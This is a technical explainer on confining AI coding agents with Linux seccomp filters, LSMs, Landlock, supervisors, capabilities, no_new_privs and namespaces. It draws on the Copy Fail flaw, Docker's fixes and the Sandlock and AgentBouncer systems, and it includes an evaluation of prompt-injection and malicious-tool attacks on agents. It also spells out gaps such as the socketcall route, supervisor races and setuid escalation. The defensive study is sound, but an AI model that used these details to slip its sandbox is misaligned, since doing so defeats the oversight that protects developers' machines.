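On 29 April 2026, researchers disclosed Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a kernel flaw reachable through the socket call, which almost every filter allows. The flaw is in the kernel's cryptography interface, which programs use by creating a socket of the family AF_ALG. A socket is an endpoint for communication, and its family determines what it communicates with. Most families connect to a network or another process, but AF_ALG connects to the kernel's encryption code.

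*Mitigating CVE-2026-31431 ("Copy Fail") in Docker Engine* (Docker, 2026) describes Docker's response to a flaw that affected every unpatched kernel shipped since 2017. An exploit was public before many Linux distributions had a fix. The flaw let an ordinary process alter the page cache, the kernel's in-memory copies of files, for any file the process could read. A hostile package in a container could become root there. Because the host and all its containers share this cache, the package could also change what the host and other containers saw when they read the same files.

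The attack needed no special privilege, only an AF_ALG socket, and Docker's default profile allowed containers to create one. Using an allowlist rather than a denylist did not prevent this, because programs need the socket call to use the network and Docker's list therefore included it. ai-jail 0.9.0 does not restrict the socket call either, and Rustbox's table does not list it.

#### A filter on the first argument

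The socket call takes the address family as its first argument. A filter can check this argument because it is a plain number, which is 38 for AF_ALG. Emily (2026), a contributor to an Openwall mailing list on open-source security, posted a suitable rule on 8 May. If the first argument to socket, or to socketpair, which creates two connected sockets, is 38, the filter returns error 97, "address family not supported". A program that can use AF_ALG but does not depend on it can treat this error as an ordinary missing feature.

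Docker added such a check to its default profile in version 29.4.2. If the hostile package tries to open an AF_ALG socket through this call, it now gets an error. A call for an ordinary internet socket has a different first argument, so npm can still download packages.

#### The older route through socketcall

Linux has another call that can create a socket, socketcall, which older 32-bit programs used for all socket operations. Its first argument selects the operation, such as creating or connecting a socket. Its second is a pointer to an array in the program's memory that holds the operation's arguments, including the address family. The filter receives the pointer but not the array, so it cannot distinguish a request for an AF_ALG socket from a request for an internet socket.

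The problem affects ordinary 64-bit containers too, because a 64-bit process can make calls under the 32-bit convention and Docker's profile permits them. Docker's developers therefore refused socketcall entirely in version 29.4.2. They assumed that most current software used the direct socket call that Linux 4.3 had given 32-bit programs.

That assumption was wrong. Older versions of glibc for 32-bit PCs send all socket operations through socketcall, and so does every 32-bit PC program written in Go. SteamCMD, a game tool, and Wine, which runs Windows programs on Linux, also depend on it. After the update, many 32-bit programs in containers lost network access. Users could restore it with a custom profile that allowed socketcall, but this also restored access to AF_ALG.

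An earlier Docker rule against little-used socket families had the same problem, and Cormack withdrew it in *Revert "Block obsolete socket families in the default seccomp profile"*. Cormack advised anyone who still wanted the rule to refuse all 32-bit calls as well. The ptrace filter in the previous section does this by killing any process that uses the 32-bit convention. Docker could not refuse 32-bit calls for all its users, but a sandbox for agents that never run 32-bit programs could, and an argument check on socket would then cover both routes.

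#### Moving the main block

In version 29.4.3, Docker's developers allowed socketcall again and moved the main block on AF_ALG to AppArmor and SELinux, the two Linux security modules (LSMs) that most distributions use. The kernel calls an LSM at fixed points in its code, including security_socket_create, which it reaches just before creating a socket. By then the kernel has copied the arguments out of the program's memory, so the same check covers both socket and socketcall. The AppArmor profile and the SELinux policy can refuse AF_ALG there without affecting other sockets.

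Docker kept the filter on the first argument of socket as an additional layer, since an LSM protects a machine only if it is active. Debian and Ubuntu normally use AppArmor. Fedora and Red Hat's distributions use SELinux, but Docker applies its SELinux rules only if the administrator starts it with SELinux support enabled. On a machine where neither is active, the filter stops a process from creating a forbidden socket through socket, but not through socketcall.

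Docker describes its changes as a way to reduce exposure until users install the kernel update, which it calls "the real fix". The changes were still useful because an administrator could install them by updating and restarting Docker, without restarting the machine. Docker says that for several days no other mitigation was available to users who did not want to wait for a new kernel. Its post does mention one alternative, stopping Linux from loading the affected modules, but this fails on kernels with the code built in.

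The same gap also affected AF_VSOCK, the socket family that connects virtual machines with their host. Docker's filter had already refused AF_VSOCK, but only through the direct socket call. Docker (2026) records in its release notes that version 29.8.0 closed the socketcall route in September, again through AppArmor and SELinux. In November, version 29.10.0 blocked obsolete socket families in both the AppArmor and seccomp profiles. The rule that Cormack withdrew had the same aim, but an LSM now covers the socketcall route, which a seccomp filter cannot check.

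### When a filter has to hand over to an LSM

A seccomp filter is enough to enforce a rule that depends only on the call number or on arguments that are plain numbers, such as "No program in this sandbox may load a kernel module". A filter also runs before the kernel starts work on the call, while an LSM check runs partway through and cannot protect the kernel code that runs before it.

A rule about a particular object needs an LSM. In the running example, the rule might let the tests read the project but not the developer's credentials. The filter receives only the memory address of the file's name, whereas an LSM checks the file the kernel has found. An LSM is also better when several system calls lead to the same operation, as socket and socketcall do. The filter's author has to find every such call and be able to check each one, while a single LSM check can cover them all.

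An administrator has to install AppArmor and SELinux policies, so a sandbox that a developer starts from an ordinary account cannot rely on having them. Landlock, a newer LSM, avoids this problem because an unprivileged process can use it to restrict itself and the programs it starts, much as it can install a seccomp filter.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes how Landlock's coverage has grown. The first version of its interface controls access to files and directories. Version 4 added rules for TCP ports, and version 6, in Linux 6.12, added limits on sending signals to other processes and on one type of local socket. A sandbox could use Landlock to let the tests read only the system libraries and the project directory. The kernel would then stop the hostile package from opening the credentials file, whichever system call the package used.

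Landlock does not fully replace the other LSMs. The features that Wang and Zheng list include no rule for socket families, so they could not have replaced AppArmor against Copy Fail. They also do not cover UDP, which most name lookups use, or restrict TCP connections to particular servers. A rule that allows port 443 therefore allows encrypted web connections to an attacker's server as well as to npm's package server.

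### Letting a supervisor decide

Some decisions depend on details that neither a filter nor Landlock can take into account, such as which server a program wants to contact. For these, a filter can return USER_NOTIF and leave the decision to a supervisor, an ordinary process outside the sandbox. Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* explains the procedure. Suppose a sandbox should let npm connect to its package server and nowhere else:

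1. The sandbox installs a filter that returns USER_NOTIF for connect. In return the kernel provides a file descriptor for receiving notifications, which the sandbox passes to the supervisor.
2. npm calls connect. The kernel runs the filter and pauses the calling thread before it starts the call.
3. The supervisor receives a notification with the 64-byte record that the filter saw, the ID of the paused thread and a number that identifies this request.
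4. The record contains only a pointer to the server's address. The supervisor follows it by reading npm's memory through a special file under /proc.
5. The supervisor replies. It can make the call fail with an error, carry out the operation itself and return the result, or tell the kernel to continue with the original call.

Reading the address from npm's memory gives the supervisor far more information than a filter has, but it brings back the time-of-check-to-time-of-use problem. If the supervisor tells the kernel to continue the call, the kernel reads the address from npm's memory again, and another thread may have replaced it by then.

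According to the manual page, the mechanism "must not be used to make security policy decisions about the system call". A supervisor may let a call continue only if the kernel or some other mechanism would block a dangerous version of it anyway. The first draft, in *For review* (Kerrisk, 2020), did not include this warning. It described a supervisor that verifies a call and then allows it to proceed, which the published page rules out.

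Two further races can cause a supervisor to read the wrong data, even if it never continues a call. The paused thread may end and the kernel may give its ID to an unrelated thread, so that the supervisor reads the wrong process's memory. A signal may also interrupt the paused call, after which the program reuses the memory that held the address and the supervisor reads whatever is there now. The supervisor can guard against both races by checking with the kernel, after each read and before using the data, that the original request is still waiting.

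The safe way to enforce a rule is for the supervisor to carry out the operation itself. It copies the arguments once, then checks and acts on that copy, so later changes to the program's memory have no effect. If the operation is opening a file, the supervisor opens it and then places the resulting file descriptor in the program, a step Linux has supported since version 5.9. However, the supervisor now acts on requests from hostile code, possibly with more privilege than that code has, so a mistake in the supervisor can defeat the sandbox.

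*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia's OpenShell, an agent sandbox that uses seccomp to intercept every socket call an agent makes and forward it to a supervisor. The supervisor checks each request against the user's policy, opens the permitted connections itself and relays the data. OpenShell also uses Landlock to limit which files the agent can use.

### Sandlock

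Wang and Zheng built Sandlock for developers who want to confine an agent's commands on their own machines without root or containers. Sandlock assigns each rule to the earliest point that can decide it reliably. Landlock handles rules about files and ports that are known in advance. A seccomp filter refuses calls for which Landlock has no equivalent. A supervisor handles only the decisions that depend on what the program does at run time. If none of these can enforce a rule without a race condition, Sandlock refuses the operation.

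Sandlock uses the safe method for network connections. The supervisor reads the destination once, checks it against a list and connects the program's socket itself, and it never lets the kernel continue the original call. The list contains addresses that Sandlock looked up when the sandbox started, so an attacker cannot bypass it by changing the address a permitted name resolves to. Sandlock can also restrict web requests by method and path, but for encrypted traffic the program has to trust a certificate that lets Sandlock read the contents.

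Starting a new program is harder because the supervisor cannot call execve on another process's behalf. It has to let the process's own call continue, and the kernel will then read the arguments again. Sandlock therefore freezes every thread and process that could change the relevant memory before it reads the arguments, and refuses the call if it cannot freeze them all.

This allows the rules to change partway through a task. In the running example, npm needs the network during installation, but the tests may not. A fixed policy has to leave the network open for the whole task. With Sandlock, the program that runs the agent can detect when the test runner starts and withdraw network access then. If the hostile code runs only during the tests, it can no longer send anything out. An install hook would still run while the network is available, but it could reach only the servers on the list.

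Wang and Zheng warn against using program names as a security boundary. A rule that blocks curl, a common download tool, from starting does not stop code that has renamed the tool or contains its own version. Wang and Zheng use the arguments passed to a new program to decide when to tighten other rules.

Sandlock passed ten checks with known correct outcomes. Six covered files and directories. Reads and writes succeeded inside the permitted directories and failed outside them, and one stage of a task could not read a private directory that another stage could. Two checks covered a permitted and a forbidden network destination, and the last two covered limits on processes and memory. The checks show that the rules work on straightforward requests. None involved a program that changed a system call's arguments during the call, so Sandlock's protection against races is supported by its design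 but not by these tests.

Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a simple command, whereas Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the same command. The difference matters for an agent that starts dozens of short commands a minute. The Redis database ran about as fast in Sandlock as outside it, at roughly 75,000 requests a second, but this test used only the default fixed rules. A small network exchange between two sandboxed programs, with messages passing through the supervisor, took 55 microseconds, compared with 20 without a sandbox. That is still negligible next to a language model request, which takes at least a tenth of a second.

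Python, Node.js, make and the test tool pytest ran unmodified once Wang and Zheng gave them access to their temporary directories. The design assumes the host kernel has no exploitable flaw. Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM, a small virtual machine with few emulated devices, for running hostile programs from several customers on one machine.

### AgentBouncer

Sandlock's rules come from a person or from the program that runs the agent. AgentBouncer instead has a language model decide on system calls that no rule covers. A seccomp filter sends a supervisor the calls that concern files, programs, processes and the network. The supervisor turns each call into a short request, such as one to open a certain file for writing. If neither a fixed profile nor an earlier decision settles the request, the model receives it with the user's task, the agent's current command and the agent's stated reason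 for running that command.

The model judges whether the request is safe and whether the task needs it. It should refuse any unsafe request, even if the task seems to need it. If the need is unclear, it should allow the request only when it is confident that no harm can follow. The same request can therefore get different answers for different tasks. For example, adding a line to the shell's startup file is reasonable if the user asked to change the shell's settings, but suspicious if the task was to update a readme.

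Asking a model about every call would be far too slow. A typical task led to about 28,000 decisions, which would have taken the model around 25 hours and cost about $13. AgentBouncer's profile of 60 fixed permissions, such as running system programs and loading libraries, settled almost 97% of them. Reusing earlier answers settled nearly all the rest, leaving about eight requests per task for the model.

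Joos and Pradel tested the system on 340 attacks. They took 85 malicious goals, such as stealing a file or opening a remote connection for an attacker, and delivered each in four ways:

- as an instruction hidden in the task description
- through a tool that secretly did more than it advertised
- through a malicious script already on the machine, which the task description told the agent to run
- through code in the project that ran during the tests or when a program loaded the project

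The last of these closely resembles the hostile package in the running example. In every case the agent also had a programming task from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems with tests that check the solutions. All attacks ran in isolated containers against decoy files and servers.

The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, the share of tasks that the agent solved when there was no attack, and the share of harmless tool calls that the defence caused to fail:

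| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved without attack | Harmless tool calls that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% | – |
| AgentSpec: fixed rules for tool calls | 28.8% | 63.5% | 25.9% |
| Drift: a model compares tool calls with a plan | 83.5% | 67.1% | 1.0% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool: a model judges each tool call | 11.5% | 1.2% | 71.6% |
| AgentSentinel: a model judges events and kills processes | 33.8% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
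| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% | 0.3% |
| AgentBouncer without its model | 0% | 8.2% | 13.9% |

Drift checks only the commands the agent issues, and a command that runs the tests looks the same whether or not the project contains hostile code, so Drift stopped none of the attacks hidden in project code. AgentBouncer stopped about 93% of them, because the hostile code still had to make system calls to do any damage. AgentSentinel also monitors what programs do, but it reacts afterwards, and in 24 attacks the full damage had occurred before it killed the process.

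In the last row, AgentBouncer runs without the model and refuses everything that its fixed profile does not permit, which makes the profile a strict allowlist of files and operations. It stopped every attack, but the agent could not save changes to the source code and often stopped calling tools after repeated failures. This profile was never meant to work alone, and a more permissive one would have done better, but somebody would have had to write it for each kind of task.

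Most of the 36 successful attacks involved requests that did not look harmful on their own, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. Others added malicious code to a shell startup file. The model could see that a program was trying to write to the file, but not the content being written. Attacks that came with an explanation in the task description succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 7% for the others, so the context that helps the model judge a request also gives an attacker some influence over the model's decision.

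On average, AgentBouncer lengthened a task from 60 to 108 seconds and added less than half a cent in model costs. When a different model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, served as both agent and judge, the share of successful attacks fell to 7.7%, so the result does not depend on one company's model. Joos and Pradel themselves adapted some of the competing systems to their agent, so the comparison is less certain than the results for AgentBouncer alone.

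The AgentBouncer paper does not discuss the race that the manual page warns about. AgentBouncer requires Linux 5.14, the first version in which a supervisor can open a file for a program and answer its request in a single step, so it may open files itself. That would avoid the race for those calls, but the paper does not explain how AgentBouncer handles others, such as deleting a file. The attacks came from an existing collection of malicious programs, adapted to carry out specific harmful actions rather than to defeat a supervisor. A program that changed a file name just after the model had approved it would be a harder test.

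## Dropped capabilities and no_new_privs

Besides checking individual system calls with a filter or a supervisor, a sandbox can reduce the privileges of the process making them. Dropping capabilities removes privileges the process already has, and no_new_privs stops it from gaining more by starting another program. In the running example, neither mechanism stops the hostile package from reading the developer's own files, but both make it harder for the package to take over the machine.

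### Root's power in 41 parts

Linux 2.2 divided the power of root, the account with user ID 0, into separate privileges called capabilities. The Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)* lists 41 of them. For example, a web server that needs a port number below 1024 can hold only CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE. An attacker who takes over the server then gets that one privilege instead of all of root's.

Five capabilities are especially dangerous in a sandbox:

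| Capability | What it permits | What the hostile package could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| CAP_SYS_ADMIN | Mounting file systems, creating most kinds of namespace and many other administrative tasks | Undo the mounts that hide files from it |
| CAP_NET_ADMIN | Changing network interfaces, routes and firewall rules | Remove a firewall rule that limits its connections |
| CAP_NET_RAW | Using raw and packet sockets | Forge network packets or record other programs' traffic |
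| CAP_SYS_PTRACE | Inspecting and controlling any process | Read secrets from the memory of other users' programs |
| CAP_SYS_MODULE | Loading and unloading kernel modules | Run its own code inside the kernel |

CAP_SYS_ADMIN covers so much that the manual page calls it "the new root" and discourages kernel developers from adding to it. They have since created narrower capabilities for some of its powers, such as CAP_BPF and CAP_PERFMON in Linux 5.8, but CAP_SYS_ADMIN still includes those powers. An administrator who grants it so that a container can mount one directory grants all its other powers too. A debugger with CAP_SYS_ADMIN can also suspend the seccomp filters of a process it is tracing, an exception to the rule that nobody can remove a filter.

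Dropping CAP_SYS_PTRACE does not prevent all tracing, because on many systems a process can trace other processes running under the same account without any capability. To stop the hostile package from tracing the developer's browser, a sandbox also needs a filter that blocks ptrace or a namespace that hides the browser's process.

### Five sets, and dropping a capability for good

Each thread has five sets of capabilities:

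| Set | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Effective | The capabilities that the kernel checks when the thread attempts a privileged operation |
| Permitted | The capabilities that the thread may switch on in its effective set |
| Inheritable | The capabilities that the thread can pass to a new program if the program's file also lists them |
| Bounding | A limit on the capabilities that a program's file can grant |
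| Ambient | The capabilities that the thread passes to ordinary programs it starts |

A careful program keeps a capability in its permitted set and adds it to its effective set only when needed. Hostile code in the same process can add it too, so clearing the effective set alone offers no protection. A thread that removes a capability from its permitted set can't get it back while it runs the same program, but it may get it back by executing another one.

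A process starts another program through execve, the system call that replaces the program it is running. During this call the kernel calculates a new permitted set:

```
new permitted = (inheritable AND file's inheritable)
             OR (file's permitted AND bounding)
             OR ambient
```

AND keeps only the capabilities that appear in both sets, and OR combines the sets. The file's sets contain the capabilities that an administrator has attached to the program file. Most programs, including npm, have none, so the first two lines give empty sets. When an ordinary user starts such a program, it receives only the ambient set, which is normally empty too.

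When root runs a program, the kernel treats the program file as if it listed all capabilities, and the formula reduces to "inheritable OR bounding". If a launcher running as root clears its permitted and effective sets but leaves the bounding set unchanged, a shell it then starts gets every capability in the bounding set, normally all 41.

To drop a capability for good, the launcher must also remove it from the bounding set, which requires CAP_SETPCAP and cannot be undone. The launcher must clear the inheritable set too, because execve can grant a capability that is in both the process's and the file's inheritable sets even if it is missing from the bounding set. The ambient set needs no separate step, since the kernel removes a capability from it when that capability leaves the permitted or inheritable set.

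*CVE-2022-24769*, in the US National Vulnerability Database, records that Docker versions before 20.10.14 mistakenly started containers with a non-empty inheritable capability set. An ordinary user in the container could gain capabilities by running a program whose file listed them as inheritable. The inheritable set never held more than the container's bounding set, so the bug weakened the separation between users inside the container but not the container's own boundary.

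An ordinary user's process doesn't have CAP_SETPCAP, so it can't shrink its bounding set unless it first creates a user namespace, where it has its own capabilities. A sandbox started from an ordinary account can instead use no_new_privs, which needs no privilege.

### What a Docker container keeps

Red Hat lists the 14 capabilities that Docker gives root in a container by default. Four of them, chown, dac_override, fowner and fsetid, relate to file ownership and permissions, and mknod lets a process create special files such as devices. With setuid and setgid, a process can change its user and group. With setpcap it can adjust its own inheritable and bounding capability sets, and with setfcap it can attach capabilities to program files. Two others, net_raw and net_bind_service, concern the network. The remaining three let a process send signals to other users' processes (kill), change its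 root directory (sys_chroot) and add to the kernel's audit log (audit_write). CAP_NET_RAW is the only one of the five dangerous capabilities in the table above that Docker grants by default.

The other 13 still give a process considerable power inside the container. With CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE, for example, root can read and change files regardless of their permissions. This includes files in a project directory shared from the host, unless Docker maps the container's root to a different host account. System package managers such as apt use several of these capabilities to install files with the right owners. An agent that runs npm and a test suite from an ordinary account normally needs none of them.

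Project Atomic (2016), a Red Hat container project, compared three ways of starting the same container. The kernel reports each set as a hexadecimal number, in which every binary digit stands for one capability:

| How the container starts | Effective set | Bounding set |
|---|---|---|
| As root, with Docker's defaults | a80425fb (14 capabilities) | a80425fb (14 capabilities) |
| As an ordinary user, with Docker's defaults | 0 | a80425fb (14 capabilities) |
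| As an ordinary user, with all capabilities dropped | 0 | 0 |

The containerized process in the second row has no capabilities, but it can gain all 14 by running a program that runs as root no matter who starts it, if the image includes one. With an empty bounding set, the same program grants no capabilities. Project Atomic therefore advised almost everyone who runs containers as an ordinary user to drop all capabilities too.

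Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends a Docker command that drops every capability, sets no_new_privs, applies a seccomp profile and runs the agent under user ID 1000. The guide lists NET_ADMIN and SYS_ADMIN as examples of the capabilities this removes, but a default Docker container already lacks both. The option actually removes the 14 capabilities that Docker grants by default.

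An empty set can break programs, because execve fails with a permission error if a program file marks its capabilities for automatic use and the bounding set withholds any of them. Some distributions ship ping this way, with CAP_NET_RAW attached. Tenable's *CIS Docker v1.3.1 L1 Docker Linux.audit*, a checklist for auditing Docker installations, notes that kernel settings can allow ping to work without CAP_NET_RAW and programs to use low port numbers without CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE.

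### How sudo becomes root

Linux lets an ordinary user start certain programs with root's privileges. The program's file belongs to root and carries a mark called the set-user-ID bit. When the developer runs sudo, the following happens:

1. The shell creates a new process, which calls execve to start sudo.
2. The kernel finds the set-user-ID bit and changes the process's effective user ID to 0. The real user ID remains the developer's, so sudo can tell who started it.
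3. The kernel treats the file as if it listed every capability, and the process receives everything in its bounding set.
4. sudo reads its rules, asks for a password if they require one, and then runs the requested command as root or refuses.

The process already has root's power at step 3, before sudo has checked anything, so only sudo's own code prevents misuse of that power. The hostile package can also start sudo, with arguments and environment variables of its choice. It doesn't know the developer's password, but it won't need it if sudo has a suitable flaw or if the machine lets the account use sudo without a password. Every other set-user-ID program on the machine offers a similar opportunity.

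Linux has special rules to protect such programs from whoever starts them. Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag* gives three examples, which it calls "ad-hoc fixes". The component that loads shared libraries treats certain environment variables differently in a set-user-ID program, since they could otherwise make the program load an attacker's library. Ordinary users can't call chroot, which changes the directory a process treats as the top of the file system, because they could use it to show the program a false password file. The kernel also treats a program differently when it starts under a debugger.

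### What no_new_privs changes

Linux 3.5 introduced both seccomp filters and the no_new_privs flag, which any process can set on itself. After that, execve gives the process no privilege that it could not have used without the call. The set-user-ID bit no longer changes the user ID, file capabilities no longer add to the permitted set, and Linux security modules no longer relax their rules for the new program.

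If the hostile package starts sudo under no_new_privs, step 2 does not happen. sudo runs under the developer's account with no extra capabilities, and it exits with an error because it needs root. An attacker who exploits a flaw in sudo therefore gains only the privileges the package already had.

Child processes inherit the no_new_privs flag, it survives execve, and no process can clear it. According to Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_NO_NEW_PRIVS* (2026), the call that sets it accepts only the value 1 and returns an error for anything else. As with filters, if the sandbox could clear the flag, the hostile package could clear it too and then start sudo.

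The no_new_privs flag only stops a process from gaining privileges through execve. A process that already holds CAP_SETUID can still change its user ID by calling setuid. A process can also receive an open file from a more privileged program through a local socket, which may be a file it could not have opened itself.

The no_new_privs flag also applies to processes, not user accounts. The kernel documentation notes that an attacker can still compromise something that runs without the flag. For example, if the sandbox lets a malicious package write to the developer's shell startup file, the package can leave a command there. The next terminal the developer opens will run that command outside the sandbox and without no_new_privs, so sudo will work normally.

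Setting no_new_privs can also weaken another layer of defence. Some security modules apply a stricter profile when a particular program starts, but they might not do so when the flag is set. The kernel documentation therefore warns against setting it in a general-purpose service launcher.

### Why a filter needs the flag first

The kernel returns EACCES if a process with neither no_new_privs nor CAP_SYS_ADMIN tries to install a seccomp filter. Filters survive execve, so without this rule an ordinary user could put a filter on a program that runs as root.

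A filter can only refuse calls, but it can do harm by reporting a refused call as successful. *seccomp(2)* gives an example. Many set-user-ID programs do one privileged task and then call setuid to return to the ordinary user's account. An attacker could write a filter that skips this call and returns 0, the value that means success. The program would continue as root, although the rest of its code was written to run as the ordinary user. If it then opened a file the user had chosen, it would do so with root's privileges.

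With no_new_privs set, the attacker can still install the filter and start the program, but the program never becomes root. A process with CAP_SYS_ADMIN may skip the flag because it already has most of the power it could gain this way.

### Few privileges without a filter, or root under one

Capabilities and no_new_privs limit a process's privilege, while a filter limits which kernel code it can reach. Two processes with opposite settings illustrate the difference. One runs under the developer's account with no capabilities and with no_new_privs set, but without a filter. The other runs as root with every capability, under a filter that refuses io_uring and the loading of kernel modules. Neither has a namespace or a Linux security module to hide files from it.

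| Attempt | Developer's account, no filter | Root, with a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Read the developer's credentials | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Read another user's private files | Fails on file permissions | Succeeds |
| Become root through sudo | Fails because of no_new_privs | Already root |
| Load a kernel module | Fails for lack of CAP_SYS_MODULE | Fails because of the filter |
| Create an io_uring ring | Succeeds | Fails because of the filter |

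Without a filter, the process can reach most of the kernel's code. Opening files, mapping memory, starting processes and creating ordinary sockets require no capability. Empty capability sets and no_new_privs would not have stopped the hostile package from reaching the Copy Fail flaw, for example, because any user could create the required socket.

A seccomp filter leaves a root process less kernel code to attack, but the process may not need a kernel flaw. The filter has to allow openat and write, since almost every program uses them, and it can't read the file names that the process passes to openat. With root's capabilities, the process can use these two calls to replace system programs or change the list of user accounts.

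### The order in which a launcher applies the restrictions

Several of these steps require a privilege that another step removes, so a launcher has to take them in the right order. Suppose it starts as root and should finish by running the agent's command under an ordinary account:

1. Create the namespaces and mounts. This needs CAP_SYS_ADMIN.
2. Empty the bounding set. This needs CAP_SETPCAP.
3. Change the group ID and then the user ID. These need CAP_SETGID and CAP_SETUID. When the last of the process's user IDs changes from 0 to an ordinary number, the kernel clears the permitted, effective and ambient sets.
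4. Clear the inheritable set.
5. Set no_new_privs.
6. Install the seccomp filter.
7. Start the agent's command with execve.

Most mistakes produce an error. If the launcher changes the user ID before the group ID, it loses CAP_SETGID and the second change fails. If it clears all its capabilities first, it can't change the user ID and stays root. A launcher that ignores this error will run the agent's command as root. If the launcher installs the filter after losing CAP_SYS_ADMIN but before setting no_new_privs, the kernel refuses the filter with EACCES.

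Changing the user ID before emptying the bounding set is a mistake that is harder to notice. The process loses all its capabilities, including the CAP_SETPCAP it needs to empty the bounding set, so the set stays full. If the launcher ignores the error, the agent's command runs under an ordinary account with an empty effective set, as intended, but can still gain privileges through a set-user-ID program. Setting no_new_privs prevents this, which is a good reason to use it as well as dropping capabilities.

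The launcher installs the filter late because it also applies to the launcher itself. The filter must allow every call the launcher makes after that, and hostile code can then make the same calls. It must allow at least execve, or step 7 fails.

Docker normally starts containers with runc, which installs the filter at different points depending on whether the user has asked for no_new_privs. If the user has, the code in Debian's version of *standard_init_linux.go* sets the flag early, which is harmless because it has no effect until the next execve, and installs the filter as late as possible. Without no_new_privs, installing a filter requires privilege, so runc has to do it before dropping capabilities. The filter must then also allow the calls that drop capabilities and change the user. In both cases, runc tells its parent process that it is ready before installing the filter, because this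 involves reading from and writing to a socket, and the filter might block those calls.

A launcher that relies on a set-user-ID helper to create its namespaces must also start the helper before setting no_new_privs, or the helper will run without the privileges it needs.

### Reading the result in /proc/self/status

A process can check its own confinement by reading /proc/self/status, a text file that the kernel generates on request. The fields starting with Cap show the five capability sets. NoNewPrivs is 1 if no_new_privs is set. Seccomp is 0 for no filtering, 1 for strict mode and 2 for filters, and Seccomp_filters gives the number of filters.

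The capability fields are easiest to read with a tool such as capsh. In a80425fb, for example, the last digit is b, which is 1011 in binary. Its bits, read from the right, show that capabilities 0 (CAP_CHOWN), 1 (CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE) and 3 (CAP_FOWNER) are present and capability 2 is absent.

In January 2026, GitHub user simonw (2026), in *Linux Container Environment Report*, published values from inside Claude Cowork on a Mac. The table compares them with the sample in Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_status(5)*, which comes from an ordinary shell with no sandbox:

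| Field | Ordinary shell | Claude Cowork, 13 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uid | 1000 | 1002 |
| CapEff | 0 | 0 |
| CapBnd | Full | Not given |
| NoNewPrivs | 0 | 1 |
| Seccomp | 0 | 2 |
| Seccomp_filters | 0 | 2 |

Claude wrote the Cowork report when asked to describe its environment, and concluded from the zero in CapEff that Cowork had dropped all capabilities. But an ordinary shell also has a zero there, because it doesn't run as root. Only CapBnd would show whether Cowork had emptied the bounding set, and the report omits it. The omission matters less because NoNewPrivs is 1, so a set-user-ID program can't grant the missing capabilities.

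The report also contains a diagram that wrongly places the virtual machine inside Bubblewrap, a Linux program for setting up sandboxes. The report's own process list shows Bubblewrap running inside the VM. The values in the table are more reliable than the diagram because Claude could read them directly from the kernel, though a copy of the raw file would have been better evidence.

The number of filters does not show which system calls they block, and the report does not list those calls. It names one filter file, unix-block.bpf, which suggests that one filter blocks Unix sockets, used to connect programs on the same machine.

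CapEff is more informative for a process that runs as root. *Locked-down defences*, the documentation of an open-source launcher for Claude Code, describes checks that a user can run inside the sandbox, including one to confirm that no_new_privs is set and another to confirm that CapEff is 0. The agent's home directory there is /root, so it evidently runs as root and would normally have a full effective set. A zero therefore shows that the launcher has removed the agent's capabilities.

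The file describes only one process, so the check has to run where the agent's commands run. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* reports that a background service in Cowork's VM, the same one the agent's commands run in, runs as root with no_new_privs turned off. That service's status would be very different from the one in the table.

The values also depend on which kernel provides them. Pluto Security (2026) ran the same check in Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's cloud service, in April and found a root process with Seccomp at 0. The service uses gVisor, which handles the agent's system calls and generates the contents of /proc. The zero means that the agent's process has no filter inside gVisor. It does not show whether gVisor has applied its usual filter to its own process, which only an administrator of the host machine could check.

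## Namespaces

A namespace can protect the developer's credentials by giving the hostile package its own view of the file system. Dropping capabilities and setting no_new_privs can't protect them, because the package runs under the account that owns the credentials file.

Filters, capabilities and namespaces each affect the package's attempt to open the credentials file differently. A filter restricts which system calls a process can make, so it can block openat, but it can't check which file the call names. Capabilities give a process specific privileges. With CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE, the package could open even files whose permissions exclude it. A namespace restricts which resources a process can name. If the package's view of the file system leaves out the home directory, the kernel carries out the call, finds nothing at that path and returns the error "no such file or directory".

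A process doesn't need a path to read a file that is already open. If the program that starts the sandbox leaves a descriptor for the credentials file open, the package can inherit the descriptor and read the file, even though the file isn't in the package's namespace.

### The eight types

The manual in Arch Linux lists eight types of namespace:

| Type | What it separates | What the agent's process no longer sees |
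|---|---|---|
| Mount | The arrangement of file systems and directories | Files outside the directories that the sandbox provides |
| Process (PID) | Process numbers | The developer's browser, terminal and other programs |
| Network | Network devices, routes and ports | The machine's connections and the servers on its local ports |
| User | User and group IDs | The IDs of other accounts |
| IPC | System V shared memory and semaphores, and POSIX message queues | Data that other programs exchange in these ways |
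| Host name (UTS) | The host name and an old kind of domain name | The machine's real name |
| Cgroup | The top of the tree of control groups, which the kernel uses to limit memory and processor time | Where its own group sits among the machine's other groups |
| Time | The clocks that count from startup | How long the machine has been running |

Some of these namespaces hide nothing until the sandbox does further setup. A new mount namespace starts as a copy of the old one, and new host name and time namespaces start with the host's values. A process namespace also needs a fresh /proc, the directory in which the kernel lists processes, because the old one still lists the host's processes.

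Namespaces also do little to reduce the kernel's attack surface, since the package can still make the same system calls to the same kernel. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security research, reports an analysis in which capabilities, seccomp and Linux security modules prevented privilege escalation more effectively than container isolation did.

### A sandbox for the test run

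Bubblewrap is a small program that creates namespaces and then starts a command inside them. It works from an ordinary account, and several agent products use it. It begins with an empty file system held in memory and adds what its arguments specify. For the developer's test run, a launcher could use this command:

```
bwrap \
  --ro-bind / / \
  --tmpfs /home/dev \
  --bind /home/dev/project /home/dev/project \
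  --ro-bind /home/dev/project/.git /home/dev/project/.git \
  --tmpfs /tmp --proc /proc --dev /dev \
  --unshare-user --unshare-pid --unshare-ipc --unshare-net \
  --new-session \
  npm test
```

According to Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)*, bubblewrap applies the file system options in the order given:

1. The first option makes the host's whole file system visible but read-only. The package can't change system programs, but at this point it could still read the credentials.
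2. The second covers the home directory with an empty temporary one, which hides the credentials.
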